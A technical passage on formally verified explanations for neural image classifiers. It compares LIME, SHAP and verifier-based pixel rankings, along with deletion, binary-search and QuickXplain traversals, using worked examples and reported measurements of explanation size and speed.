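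$$\max(p_1, p_2) + 0.1\,p_3 - 0.5$$

The image (1, 1, 1) scores 0.6. We remove one pixel at a time by setting it to 0. Removing $p_1$ or $p_2$ leaves the score at 0.6, because the other one keeps the maximum at 1. Removing $p_3$ lowers the score to 0.5. The drops are 0, 0 and 0.1, so $p_3$ ranks first and the other two tie for last.

The minimal formal explanations are {$p_1$} and {$p_2$}, and neither contains the top-ranked pixel, $p_3$. If $p_1$ stays at 1, the score is at least 0.5 whatever values the other two pixels take, so {$p_1$} is sufficient. The same is true of {$p_2$}. If only $p_3$ is fixed, the other two can both go to 0, which lowers the score to −0.4, so {$p_3$} is not sufficient.

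A bound wouldn't help, since the largest drops from changing each pixel alone are also 0, 0 and 0.1. These drops are correct, but each measures the effect of removing one pixel while all the others stay, which is zero for either of two pixels that can replace each other. Such pairs are probably common in photographs, because neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information.

In this example, the mistake is harmless if the ranking is used only as a traversal order. The traversal frees $p_1$ first, then has to keep $p_2$, and then frees $p_3$, which leaves a minimal explanation of one pixel. The heat map is still misleading, because its only bright pixel is one that the decision doesn't need.

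### LIME: removing many segments at once

To notice that two pixels back each other up, a method has to remove both. LIME does this by altering many parts of the image together. Ribeiro and colleagues set out this procedure for images:

1. Divide the image into segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies of the image. Each copy corresponds to a row of zeros and ones, one for each segment, where 1 keeps the segment and 0 greys it out. The program draws at random how many segments to keep and then which ones.
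3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the zeros and ones.

In this notation the original image is a row of ones, as *LIMEtree* (2020) points out. The linear model is $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j$, where $z'_j$ is the entry for segment $j$ and $w_j$ becomes that segment's score. The fit makes the following sum over all copies $z$ as small as possible:

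$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weights fall, so a small $\sigma$ means that only copies close to the original count. (Ribeiro and colleagues write the linear model without the constant $w_0$, but the calculations below include one.)

To keep the result readable, LIME gives at most $K$ segments a nonzero score. It selects them with the Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 in their example with Inception, an image network from Google.

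LIME runs the classifier once for each copy. In 2016 it took around 10 minutes to explain one prediction by Inception. On the much smaller digit network of Wu and colleagues, it took about 9 seconds per image. With 5,000 copies, it explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop.

#### Scores for segments

LIME fits its model to the zeros and ones, not to the pixels themselves, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) makes explicit, so all the pixels in a segment get the same score. With $K = 10$, an image has at most eleven different scores, ten for the selected segments and zero for the rest, so ranking single pixels requires another rule to order those within each group.

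The borders between segments also affect the result. LIME draws them with an algorithm called Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the segmentation crucial for the explanation. If a segment contains both the edge of a digit and a piece of background, LIME gives both the same weight.

LIME can also have the black-pixel problem, depending on the colour that replaces a missing segment. Uniform grey changes a black segment, so LIME can detect that the darkness mattered. If LIME fills each segment with its own average colour, a fully black segment stays black and scores zero, apart from sampling noise.

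LIME also does not use a perturbation radius. It greys out patches, which is a large change, so its ranking may be a poor guide to what happens when each pixel can change by only half a percent.

LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. The tone is everywhere in the picture, so the presence or absence of particular segments can't explain the label.

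#### The example again

A linear fit solves the problem of the two pixels that can replace each other, at least at first. If each of the three pixels is a segment and the score is fitted to all eight possible images with equal weights, the pixels get coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ now rank above $p_3$, as they should. $p_1$ gets 0.5 because removing it lowers the score by 1 when $p_2$ is missing, which is the case in half of the images, and doesn't change the score when $p_2$ is present.

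LIME, though, gives less weight to images with more pixels removed. With pixels of 0 and 1, the squared distance is the number of removed pixels, so an image with $k$ pixels removed has weight $\rho^k$, where $\rho = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. The fitted score of $p_1$ is the weighted share of images in which $p_2$ is missing, which is $\rho/(1+\rho)$, and $p_2$ gets the same score. The score of $p_3$ is always 0.1.

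| Factor for each removed pixel | $p_1$ and $p_2$ | $p_3$ | Linear model at (1, 1, 1); the true score is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1/99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

When the factor is 1/9, all three pixels tie. Below that, $p_3$ ranks first again, and as the weights concentrate on the original image, the scores approach 0, 0 and 0.1, the same as from removing one pixel at a time. This happens because a very local fit gives little weight to the images in which the other two pixels are both missing, and the effect of those pixels shows up only in those images. The width $\sigma$ therefore helps determine which pixels rank highest.

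The same kind of fit gives a nonzero score to pixel 2 in the image (1, 1, 3), which scored zero in every ranking based on single pixels. Over the eight images made by setting pixels to 0 or leaving them, weighted equally, the three pixels score 6, −2 and 8. The minus sign means that the presence of pixel 2 counts against class 1, so sorting by signed score would free it first, as if it were the safest pixel. The sign causes the same problem here as with reversal, because removing pixel 2 means darkening it, while the danger comes from brightening it.

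#### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values to divide the prediction among the features. To compute a pixel's value, one adds the pixels to a blank image in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when that pixel is added. In the example, $p_1$ raises the score by 1 if it comes before $p_2$ and by 0 if it comes after, so its value is 0.5. The values for the three pixels are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the same as from the unweighted fit. Exact computation takes far too long for many pixels or segments, because the number of partial images doubles with each additional one. KernelSHAP, a version that works from samples, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) note that its weights come from the theory of Shapley values instead of distance, and that its scores plus a constant always add up to the prediction.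 Here the constant is the score of the blank image, −0.5, and −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 gives 0.6. However, every feature gets a value, so the result isn't short, and if only the few largest values are kept, they and the constant no longer add up to the prediction.

### LIME's gap at the explained image

In the last column of the table above, with equal weights, the linear model gives the image (1, 1, 1) a score of 0.85, but the classifier gives it 0.6. The explanation therefore misstates the prediction it is supposed to explain. LIME's procedure doesn't prevent this, because it minimises the error over all the copies together and doesn't require the linear model to match the classifier on the original image.

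Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), likewise warns that LIME's linear approximation can be very different from the network. Koriche and colleagues measured how large the difference gets at the explained input itself. Their measure is the gap

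$$|g(x') - f(x)|$$

between the value of the linear model for the original input and the network's actual output. They trained small networks on 16 public datasets, eight for classification and eight for predicting a number, and explained ten inputs from each. LIME could use five weights per explanation and 5,000 samples, in which about a quarter of the features differed from the original.

There was a gap in all 160 cases. The average gap for a dataset ranged from 0.026, on one about medical charges, to 0.783, on a classification dataset called Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was larger than 1. Koriche and colleagues describe this as further off than the distance between the two classes, but they label the classes −1 and +1, so a gap of 1 is only half that distance. A gap larger than 1 is still serious, because if the true label is +1 and the linear model falls short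 by more than 1, its value is negative and it points to the wrong class.

They also compared LIME's model with their alternative, a linear model that likewise has only five weights but must reproduce the prediction exactly. LIME's model often fitted the samples better on average, and this advantage tended to be larger when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.92). So LIME's model gained its better fit by being less accurate at the one input the user asked about.

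Koriche and colleagues also tested nearby inputs with the same weighted sum as the original, which makes them equivalent to it under the explanation, and measured how often the network decided them differently. On Nomao, it did so for 40.5% of the inputs matched using LIME's weights and 22.5% of those matched using the exact model's. On a dataset of credit applications, the figures were 4.3% and 0.7%. LIME did worse on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. For datasets where the target is a number, the measure was average squared error.

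More samples did not help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, the exact models with 100 samples had lower errors than LIME with 100,000. Random noise shrinks as the sample grows, so the remaining error must come from LIME's fitting objective.

These datasets are all tables rather than images, and the experiment turned them into yes-or-no features. In the classification cases, the network returned only a label, which jumps from −1 to +1, whereas LIME for images normally fits a probability that changes gradually. The gaps could well be smaller for image classifiers, but the same cause applies to image segments, because a few weights have to fit a whole neighbourhood of altered images and nothing requires the fitted model to match the classifier on the original image.

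The gap matters to anyone who reads LIME's weights as an account of the decision, because the weights should then add up to something close to the actual prediction. One subtraction is enough to check this. A traversal order depends only on how the weights compare with one another, so a gap need not affect it. In the three-pixel example, the fit with the largest gap had the best ranking, and its whole error was in the constant. SHAP gave the same three scores with a constant of −0.5 instead of −0.25, and had no gap.

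## From a ranking to a minimal explanation

The deletion algorithm is the usual way to turn a ranking into a proven explanation. It starts with the whole image and removes pixels one at a time, checking each removal with a verifier.

### The deletion algorithm

The algorithm builds two lists, one of freed pixels and one of kept pixels, and both start empty. It goes through the pixels in the traversal order, normally from least to most important, and treats each one as follows:

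1. Ask the verifier whether the decision stays the same when this pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary together within the radius. Every other pixel stays at its value, including those the algorithm hasn't reached yet.
2. If the verifier proves that the decision stays the same, free the pixel.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep the pixel and store the counterexample with it.

After the last pixel, the kept pixels are the explanation.

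The pixels have to vary together in step 1. In the earlier classifier with two pixels that can replace each other, either one can go dark without changing the decision as long as the other stays bright. Testing each pixel alone would free both, and the decision could then change if both went dark.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an image of nine pixels, tested in numerical order. The verifier proves that pixels 1, 2 and 3 can vary. It finds a counterexample when pixel 4 varies along with them, so pixel 4 stays fixed. The same happens with pixel 5. Pixels 6, 7 and 9 can also vary, but pixel 8 can't. The explanation is the set of fixed pixels, {4, 5, 8}.

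This run also produces three different counterexample images without extra computation. The one for pixel 8 must change pixel 8, because the verifier has already proven that changes to pixels 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 alone can't alter the decision. It leaves pixels 4 and 5 unchanged.

The algorithm is older than neural network verification. Huang and Marques-Silva liken it to a 1991 method for linear programs and trace the idea to even earlier work in other fields. A linear program has a list of linear constraints that a solution must satisfy. When no solution exists, the 1991 method drops constraints one at a time until it is left with a small group that still contradict one another. In the image version, each constraint fixes one pixel at its value, and a set of pixels is sufficient if the constraints on its pixels contradict the claim that the class changes.

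### Why one pass is enough

The result is sufficient because the algorithm frees a pixel only when a proof covers it and all the pixels already freed. The last successful check therefore covers exactly the pixels that are free at the end. The same is true at every step, so a user can stop early and still have a sufficient set, made up of the kept pixels and the untested ones.

The result is also minimal, even though the algorithm tests each pixel only once. Suppose it keeps pixel $i$ when 50 pixels are free, and 600 are free by the end. It still couldn't free pixel $i$, because the counterexample stored for pixel $i$ changes only that pixel and some of the first 50. Those 50 are still free, so freeing pixel $i$ would allow the same counterexample. Freeing more pixels only adds allowed images, so it can't remove a counterexample. Huang and Marques-Silva call this property monotonicity, and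 it means a second pass wouldn't free any more pixels.

Monotonicity also means that if no single pixel can be dropped, no group can be dropped either. If we could drop pixels $i$ and $j$ together, we could also drop $i$ alone, because keeping $j$ fixed only shrinks the set of allowed images.

This argument for minimality holds only if the verifier always reaches an answer. The algorithm also keeps any pixel for which the verifier reaches no answer, and it has no stored counterexample for such a pixel.

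### Six pixels in two orders

Consider a linear classifier with six pixels whose margin for the given image is 6. The absolute weights of the pixels are 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and each freed pixel may move by 1 in either direction. A pixel can therefore lower the margin by at most its weight. Because a linear classifier simply adds up the contributions of its pixels, a group of freed pixels can lower the margin by at most the sum of their weights. The group is safe if this sum is less than 6. (At exactly 6, the two classes could tie, which counts as unsafe here.)

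| Least important first: weight | Sum if freed | Result | Most important first: weight | Sum if freed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | free | 4 | 4 | free |
| 1 | 2 | free | 3 | 7 | keep |
| 1 | 3 | free | 2 | 6 | keep |
| 2 | 5 | free | 1 | 5 | free |
| 3 | 8 | keep | 1 | 6 | keep |
| 4 | 9 | keep | 1 | 6 | keep |

If we name the pixels by their weights, testing them from least to most important leaves {4, 3}, and the reverse order leaves {3, 2, 1, 1}. Both explanations are minimal, but the second is twice as large and omits the pixel with the largest weight, so reading it as a list of the most influential pixels would be misleading. The pixel with weight 4 is missing only because the algorithm tested it first, when the whole margin was still available. Freeing it used up most of the margin, so almost all the other pixels had to stay.

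{4, 3} is also the minimum explanation, because fixing only one pixel leaves the others with a sum of at least 8. This image has eight minimal explanations: {4, 3}, three with 4, 2 and one of the 1s, and four with four pixels each. Each of them results from some traversal order. To get a particular one, we test all the pixels outside it first. We can free all of those pixels because the set is sufficient, and after that we can't free any pixel in the set. So there is always an order that leads to the minimum explanation, but we don't know in advance which one.

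### When pixels interact

For a linear classifier, going from least to most important always leads to the minimum. Suppose there is some group of $k$ pixels that we can safely free. The $k$ pixels with the smallest weights have a sum that is no larger, so we can safely free them too. The algorithm frees exactly these small-weight pixels until the next one doesn't fit, and after that no larger one fits either, so no other order can free more pixels. (If some pixels are almost black or white and have less room to move, we can use the largest drop that each can cause instead of its weight.)

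This proof relies on the drop caused by a group being the sum of the drops caused by its members. In a neural network, that is generally false. Take a classifier with three pixels between 0 and 1 that accepts an image when this score is positive:

$$\max\big(p_1, \min(p_2, p_3)\big) + 0.1\,p_2 + 0.1\,p_3 - 0.5$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function. Pixels $p_2$ and $p_3$ can replace $p_1$ only if both are bright. The image (1, 1, 1) scores 0.7. Darkening $p_1$ alone doesn't lower the score, while darkening either of the others alone lowers it by 0.1, so $p_1$ ranks as the least important pixel.

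The algorithm frees $p_1$ first. If either of the other two can also go dark, the score can fall to −0.4, so the algorithm has to keep both and returns the explanation {$p_2$, $p_3$}. In the opposite order, it frees $p_2$ and $p_3$, because the score stays at 0.5 or above as long as $p_1$ is bright, and returns {$p_1$}. Reversing the ranking halves the size of the explanation, even though the ranking measured the effect of each single pixel exactly. Ranking the remaining pixels again after every step wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the first step.

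For a network, testing the least important pixels first is a heuristic that tends to work when the effects of the pixels roughly add up.

### Binary search

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of VeriX+, presented at the AAAI conference, that usually needs fewer checks than there are pixels.

With a good ranking, the traversal begins with a long run of pixels that can all be freed. VeriX+ therefore splits the ordered list in half and uses the verifier to check whether the entire first half can vary at once. If it can, that single check frees all of its pixels, and VeriX+ tests the second half the same way. When a batch fails, VeriX+ splits it again, down to single pixels if necessary, and finishes the earlier part of the list before starting the later part.

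Testing pixels in batches gives the same explanation as testing them one at a time, provided the verifier always returns a definite answer. If a batch passes, then by monotonicity each of its pixels would also have passed in its turn. If a batch fails, this shows only that at least one of its pixels has to stay, so the program searches the batch to find which. When it tests a single pixel, it has already freed the same earlier pixels as the one-at-a-time search would have.

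In the best case, the network is robust at the chosen radius and two checks free the whole image. In the worst case, every pixel has to stay and all the batch tests are wasted. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of checks $k_m$ for $m$ pixels is then given by

$$k_{2m} = 2k_m + 1, \qquad k_{2m+1} = k_{m+1} + k_m + 1$$

with $k_2 = 2$ and $k_3 = 4$. The extra 1 is the failed test of the first half. For 784 pixels this comes to 1,295 checks, about two-thirds more than testing them one by one.

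### QuickXplain

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for problems with too many constraints, also splits the pixels into halves but doesn't always follow the ranking. If the first half fails, it tests the second half while the first stays fixed. If the second half passes, QuickXplain frees it, even though those pixels rank as more important. If both halves fail, it works through the first half with the second still fixed, and then through the second.

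As a result, QuickXplain may find a different minimal explanation, which can be an advantage when the order is bad. In the six-pixel example with the most important pixels first, QuickXplain cannot free the first half, 4, 3 and 2, because they sum to 9. It can free the second half, the three 1s, which sum to 3, and then the 2 as well. It keeps 4 and 3, which is the minimum explanation, while the other two searches keep four pixels when given the same order.

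| Search | Fewest checks for $m$ pixels | Most checks for $m$ pixels | Range for 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $m$ | $m$ | 784 |
| Binary search | 2 | $k_m$, as above | 2 to 1,295 |
| QuickXplain | $\lfloor \log_2 m \rfloor + 1$ | $2(m-1)$ | 10 to 1,566 |

Both faster searches need the fewest checks when no pixel has to stay in the explanation and the most when every pixel does, so they are worth using when the explanation is small compared with the image. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted QuickXplain to neural networks but didn't use it in their experiments, because initial tests on their five-input networks suggested it would need more checks than going through the inputs one by one.

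Wu and colleagues found that their version of QuickXplain, with the bound-based ranking, needed an average of 437 and 211 checks on two digit networks, well below the 784 it would take to check each pixel once. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, where nearly half of the 1,024 pixels had to stay, it needed 985, so it saved hardly anything. With the same ranking, Huang and Marques-Silva's version always needed more checks. Wu and colleagues' version needed 24% to 33% fewer because it doesn't retest a single pixel when the previous check has already shown that the pixel must stay.

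The VeriX+ paper also compares its method with dichotomic search, which Izza and colleagues used in 2024. Dichotomic search runs a binary search for the next pixel to keep, then starts again from the beginning. This can take several checks for every kept pixel, and on one traffic-sign network it averaged 3,826 checks, nearly four times the number of pixels. Part of the difference from VeriX+ comes from the ranking, because the dichotomic search used the older occlusion-style order and had to keep many more pixels.

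### Checking the likeliest rival first

The verifier in VeriX+ compares the predicted class with one rival at a time, so a single check on a ten-class network can require nine separate queries. The program can free a pixel only if it has a proof for all nine rivals, but one counterexample is enough to keep the pixel. It therefore needs fewer queries if it first checks a rival that yields a counterexample.

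VeriX+ sorts the rival classes by their scores for the original image and starts with the highest, because if an allowed change can alter the decision, the new class is usually one that already scored close to the original. A check that fails may take only one question to the verifier, but a check that succeeds always takes nine. If the verifier can decide every question, their order doesn't change the result of the check or the explanation.

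This should save more time when more pixels have to stay, and the measurements of Wu and colleagues are broadly consistent with that. The time fell by 9% and 12% on the two digit networks, where less than a quarter of the pixels stayed. On the four networks for colour images, where more than half stayed, it fell by between 18% and 36%.

### The time saved

Wu and colleagues measured the average time per explanation for the first 100 test images of each set, leaving out images whose explanation was empty. The radius was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the colour images. For each set, they tested a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. Each column of the table adds one improvement to those before it, and the times are in seconds.

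| Network | VeriX, one pixel at a time | Likeliest rival first | Binary search | Bound-based ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 92.3 | 81.4 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 439.2 | 398.9 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 614.9 | 488.0 | 233.8 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,897.6 | 1,312.7 | 394.0 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 438.0 | 357.7 | 292.2 | 238.8 |
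| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,617.0 | 1,033.5 | 448.2 | 371.1 |

On the convolutional digit network, the time fell by 90%, from 439.2 to 42.0 seconds. This was the best result of the six; on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the time fell by less than half. Most of the gain on digits came from binary search, as we would expect when about 87% of the pixels can be freed.

The large benefit of binary search on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network is more surprising, because roughly two-thirds of the pixels had to stay. A successful check needs nine proofs, while a failed one can end at the first counterexample. Binary search may have helped because it replaces many successful checks with a few large ones, and the failed checks it adds may be quick.

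With the bound-based ranking, QuickXplain took 13% to 33% longer than binary search on these networks and shrank the explanations by less than one pixel on average. With the older ranking, it shrank them by up to 63 pixels. This fits the six-pixel example, where QuickXplain helped because the pixels were badly ordered.

A good order doesn't necessarily save time when the program tests pixels one by one. In the original VeriX experiments, explaining a digit took 175 seconds with the occlusion-style order and 157 seconds with a random one. For traffic signs, the times were 854 and 814 seconds. The number of checks was the same for both orders. The occlusion-style order was probably slower because it freed more pixels, so the verifier had to prove more claims and search a larger range of images for each.

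### How far an explanation is from the minimum

None of these searches shows whether a smaller explanation exists, but Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, bound how much smaller it could be. The size of any sufficient set is an upper bound on the size of the minimum. They compute a lower bound at the same time, and dividing the upper bound by the lower gives the largest possible ratio of the explanation's size to the minimum. If the program has found a sufficient set of 7 pixels and proven that any sufficient set needs at least 5, its explanation is at most 7/5 times the minimum size.

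The lower bound comes from small groups of pixels that can alter the decision, since every sufficient set must contain at least one pixel from each such group. Bassan and Katz count the pixels that can alter it alone and add the size of the smallest set of other pixels that includes at least one from every pair that can alter it only together. Finding that smallest set is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is hard in general, though solvers often handle it quickly. A weaker bound is simpler to get. If we pick pairs that have no pixel in common, a sufficient set must contain a different pixel from each, so the number of pairs picked is also a lower bound.

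In the six-pixel example, no single pixel has a weight of 6 or more. The only pairs that reach 6 are {4, 3} and {4, 2}, and pixel 4 is in both, so the lower bound on the size of a sufficient set is 1. The explanation {4, 3} therefore has a proven ratio of 2. Groups of three raise the bound to 2, because the pixels 3, 2 and one of the 1s also reach 6 without pixel 4. This proves that {4, 3} is a minimum explanation and that {3, 2, 1, 1} is exactly twice the minimum size.

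Bassan and Katz stop at pairs because larger groups soon become too numerous. A digit image has 784 pixels, 306,936 pairs, and more than 80 million groups of three. Checks on one or two pixels are fast because all the other pixels stay fixed. An incomplete list of pairs still gives a valid, though weaker, bound.

The same information speeds up the search for the explanation. The program never has to test a pixel that can alter the decision by itself, and once it frees one pixel of a pair, it must keep the other. Bassan and Katz also reuse counterexamples. They set the freed pixels to their values in an earlier counterexample, then keep any remaining pixel that can now alter the decision by itself. Their third shortcut is a repeated binary search, much like the dichotomic search of Izza and colleagues.

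Bassan and Katz tested the method on small networks for MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size. A freed pixel could take any value, the traversal order came from LIME, and each image had one hour on a single processor core. After an hour, the average ratio was 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for clothing. They also reimplemented the one-by-one search of Ignatiev and colleagues with the same verifier and LIME order. On digits, their own program settled 40.4% more pixels in the hour than this search did, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller.

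They also tried patches of pixels instead of single ones, which suits LIME because it already scores patches. With patches, every run finished within the hour, but the explanations were larger because keeping a patch means keeping all of its pixels. The proven ratio became much worse for digits and 39% worse for clothing when they compared the result with the minimum in single pixels, but it improved slightly when they compared the result with the smallest explanation made of patches.

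The ratios of 1.61 and 1.19 probably make the method look better than it is. Bassan and Katz chose the 100 images in each set on which the network was least confident, so the margins were small and changing a single pixel could often alter the decision. Allowing pixels to change without limit had the same effect. At a radius of 5%, changing one or two pixels would rarely alter the decision, and the lower bound could be close to zero. Wu and colleagues suspected that their original digit explanations, computed at that radius, were already close to the minimum, because the better ranking of VeriX+ made them only slightly smaller. This is reasonable, but they had no lower bound to test it against.

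## How much the ranking changes the size of the explanation

For the six-pixel classifier with weights 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a good order gave an explanation of two pixels and the opposite order gave four. The average over all 720 orders is just under three.

An image with hundreds of pixels has too many possible orders to try them all, so researchers have compared a few orders on the same network, images and radius. The differences in explanation size range from almost nothing to nearly a factor of three.

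### Orders that ignore the network

Ignatiev and colleagues tried three orders on their small networks for telling two digits apart, with no radius to limit the changes. They show the results for one handwritten 1 and one handwritten 3. None of the three orders uses information about the network.

By default, Ignatiev and colleagues went through the pixels row by row from the top left corner to the bottom right. This freed the top of the image, where the whole margin was still available, and kept the bottom in the explanation. They call the result perfectly correct from a logical point of view but admit it gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

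They then started with the pixels farthest from the centre, because the important part of a picture is usually near the middle. Their third order started with the dark pixels, so the light ones would tend to stay. They suggest that such orders can make explanations easier for people to interpret. However, none of the explanations of the 1 follows its shape exactly. The area of a 1 often lies inside the area of some 3, so the explanation also has to fix pixels outside the 1 to rule out a 3.

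These examples are pictures of two digits, and Ignatiev and colleagues don't give the size of the explanation for each order. Across their digit experiments, the average explanation contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The examples therefore show that changing the order can move an explanation to a different part of the image, but not how much smaller a good order makes it.

### A sensitivity ranking against a random order

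Wu and colleagues measured how explanation size differs between VeriX's sensitivity ranking and a random ranking, using a radius of 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB. They repeated the comparison with an approximate verifier, which is faster but more often returns no answer. The sizes are average numbers of pixels.

| Image set and verifier | Sensitivity order | Random order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
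| MNIST, complete verifier | 180.6 | 294.2 | 39% |
| MNIST, approximate verifier | 330.8 | 467.4 | 29% |
| GTSRB, complete verifier | 357.0 | 383.5 | 7% |
| GTSRB, approximate verifier | 385.2 | 400.2 | 4% |

A single random order could give an unusually large explanation by chance, so Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images. The sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation than the random orders, often much smaller. Repeatedly shuffling the pixels therefore looks like an inefficient way to find a small explanation.

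On MNIST, the verifier mattered even more than the order. A random order with the complete verifier left 294.2 pixels, fewer than the 330.8 left by the sensitivity order with the approximate verifier, which often fails to reach an answer. On GTSRB, the same two combinations were almost equal, at 383.5 and 385.2 pixels.

The 7% on GTSRB could mean that the order hardly matters for traffic signs or that this ranking suits them badly. The ranking sets each pixel to 0, which is a very large change compared with a radius of 0.5%. Later experiments suggest that the ranking is the cause.

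### Replacing occlusion with proven bounds

For VeriX+, Wu and colleagues replaced the sensitivity ranking with one based on a proven lower bound on the class score within the radius. They tested both rankings on the six networks from the timing experiments, again at a radius of 5% for MNIST and 1% for GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The last two columns use QuickXplain.

| Network | Sensitivity order | Bound order | Reduction | Sensitivity order, QuickXplain | Bound order, QuickXplain |
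|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 4% | 186.3 | 179.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 5% | 105.7 | 100.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 37% | 485.0 | 333.4 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 37% | 506.0 | 355.3 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 21% | 582.4 | 465.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 17% | 652.9 | 552.8 |

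On traffic signs, the better ranking made the explanation more than a third smaller, so ranking can matter a great deal for these images. The earlier 7% probably reflects a weak ranking, though the comparison isn't exact because the radius was 0.5% then and 1% here.

The last two columns show that adding QuickXplain to the bound order barely reduces the size of the explanation. Wu and colleagues report a 38% reduction on GTSRB from the two combined, but the bound order alone accounts for nearly all of it.

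The order also changed which part of the picture the explanation covered. For one 30 mph sign, VeriX kept 276 pixels, many scattered around the background, while VeriX+ kept 117, mostly in the middle of the sign and especially on the number. Wu and colleagues think the smaller explanation makes more sense, but they selected this one example, and both sets of pixels are sufficient for the decision.

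The gain on the MNIST digits was only 4% to 5%. Order still matters on MNIST, because random orders in the VeriX experiment gave much larger explanations. The two rankings may have been about equally good there, since VeriX uses reversal instead of deletion on MNIST.

### Four orders on the same networks

De Palma and colleagues compared the VeriX and VeriX+ rankings with two versions of their own FaVeX ranking, which uses a proven bound on the margin. One version computes the bound with intervals and the other with α-CROWN, which is tighter. They used the same program and verifier for all four rankings, so only the ranking changes within each row of the table.

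| ReLUs | Image set and radius | Images | VeriX | VeriX+ | FaVeX, intervals | FaVeX, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 10% | 100 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 79.9 |
| 20 | GTSRB, 5% | 100 | 737.0 | 357.3 | 355.5 | 352.3 |
| 100 | MNIST, 20% | 100 | 94.0 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 102.4 |
| 100 | GTSRB, 10% | 100 | 851.6 | 289.6 | 287.3 | 287.0 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10, 0.8% | 100 | 310.6 | 222.7 | 221.0 | 204.2 |
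| about 25,000 | MNIST, 25% | 10 | 282.8 | 247.4 | 254.7 | 289.9 |
| about 25,000 | CIFAR-10, 3.1% | 10 | 765.5 | 468.9 | 466.4 | 462.1 |
| about 230,000 | MNIST, 25% | 3 | 547.0 | 429.3 | 456.7 | 552.3 |
| about 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 6.3% | 3 | 945.0 | 735.7 | 729.3 | 733.3 |

(The sizes count input features. For colour images these may be single colour values instead of whole pixels, so it is safest to compare them only within a row.)

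#### The weakness of the VeriX order on colour images

The VeriX order gave the largest explanations in every row for colour images. On the GTSRB network with 100 ReLUs, they were almost three times as large as those from any of the bound-based orders.

A bad order can reverse a comparison between networks. With the three bound-based orders, the GTSRB network with 100 ReLUs had smaller explanations than the one with 20, although its freed pixels could change by twice as much. De Palma and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger network is more robust. The VeriX order alone would not have given that sign, because with it the larger network had larger explanations, 851.6 against 737.0.

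We don't know whether the VeriX order was better than chance on these networks, because neither De Palma and colleagues nor the VeriX+ experiments included a random order. A ranking based on the signed drop can do worse than chance.

This can happen with the six-pixel classifier. Suppose its two heaviest pixels have weights −4 and −3, so that brightening them lowers the margin, and every pixel has a brightness of 1. Setting these two pixels to 0 then raises the margin by 4 and 3 points, so they come first in the order as the safest pixels. The algorithm frees the pixel with weight −4, which uses up 4 of the 6 points of margin. It has to keep the pixel with weight −3, and can then free only one pixel of weight 1. The explanation ends up with four pixels, which is one more than the average for a random order and twice the minimum.

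#### Where the VeriX+ order beats the newer one

On MNIST, the VeriX+ order gave the smallest explanations on three of the four networks. On the fourth, which was the smallest network, the interval version of FaVeX gave explanations that were smaller by about one pixel.

The α-CROWN version did particularly badly on digits. Its explanations were larger than those from the old VeriX order on three of the four networks. On the network with 100 ReLUs, they were 32% larger than those from the VeriX+ order.

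On colour images, one of the two FaVeX versions was always best. Its gain over the VeriX+ order was between 0.9% and 1.5% in four cases and 8% in the fifth, the CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLUs. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the VeriX ranking with any of the bound-based ones, and the choice among those mattered much less, except on digits.

The two FaVeX columns differ only in how tight the bounds are. On MNIST, the looser interval bounds gave explanations that were 11% to 19% smaller. The tighter bounds gave smaller explanations in four of the five colour rows, but the difference exceeded 1% in only one of them. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues chose software for VeriX+, the package with the tighter interval bounds gave smaller explanations on their fully connected networks. Tighter bounds therefore don't reliably produce a better ranking, so it is better to test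 a ranking on a few images before choosing it.

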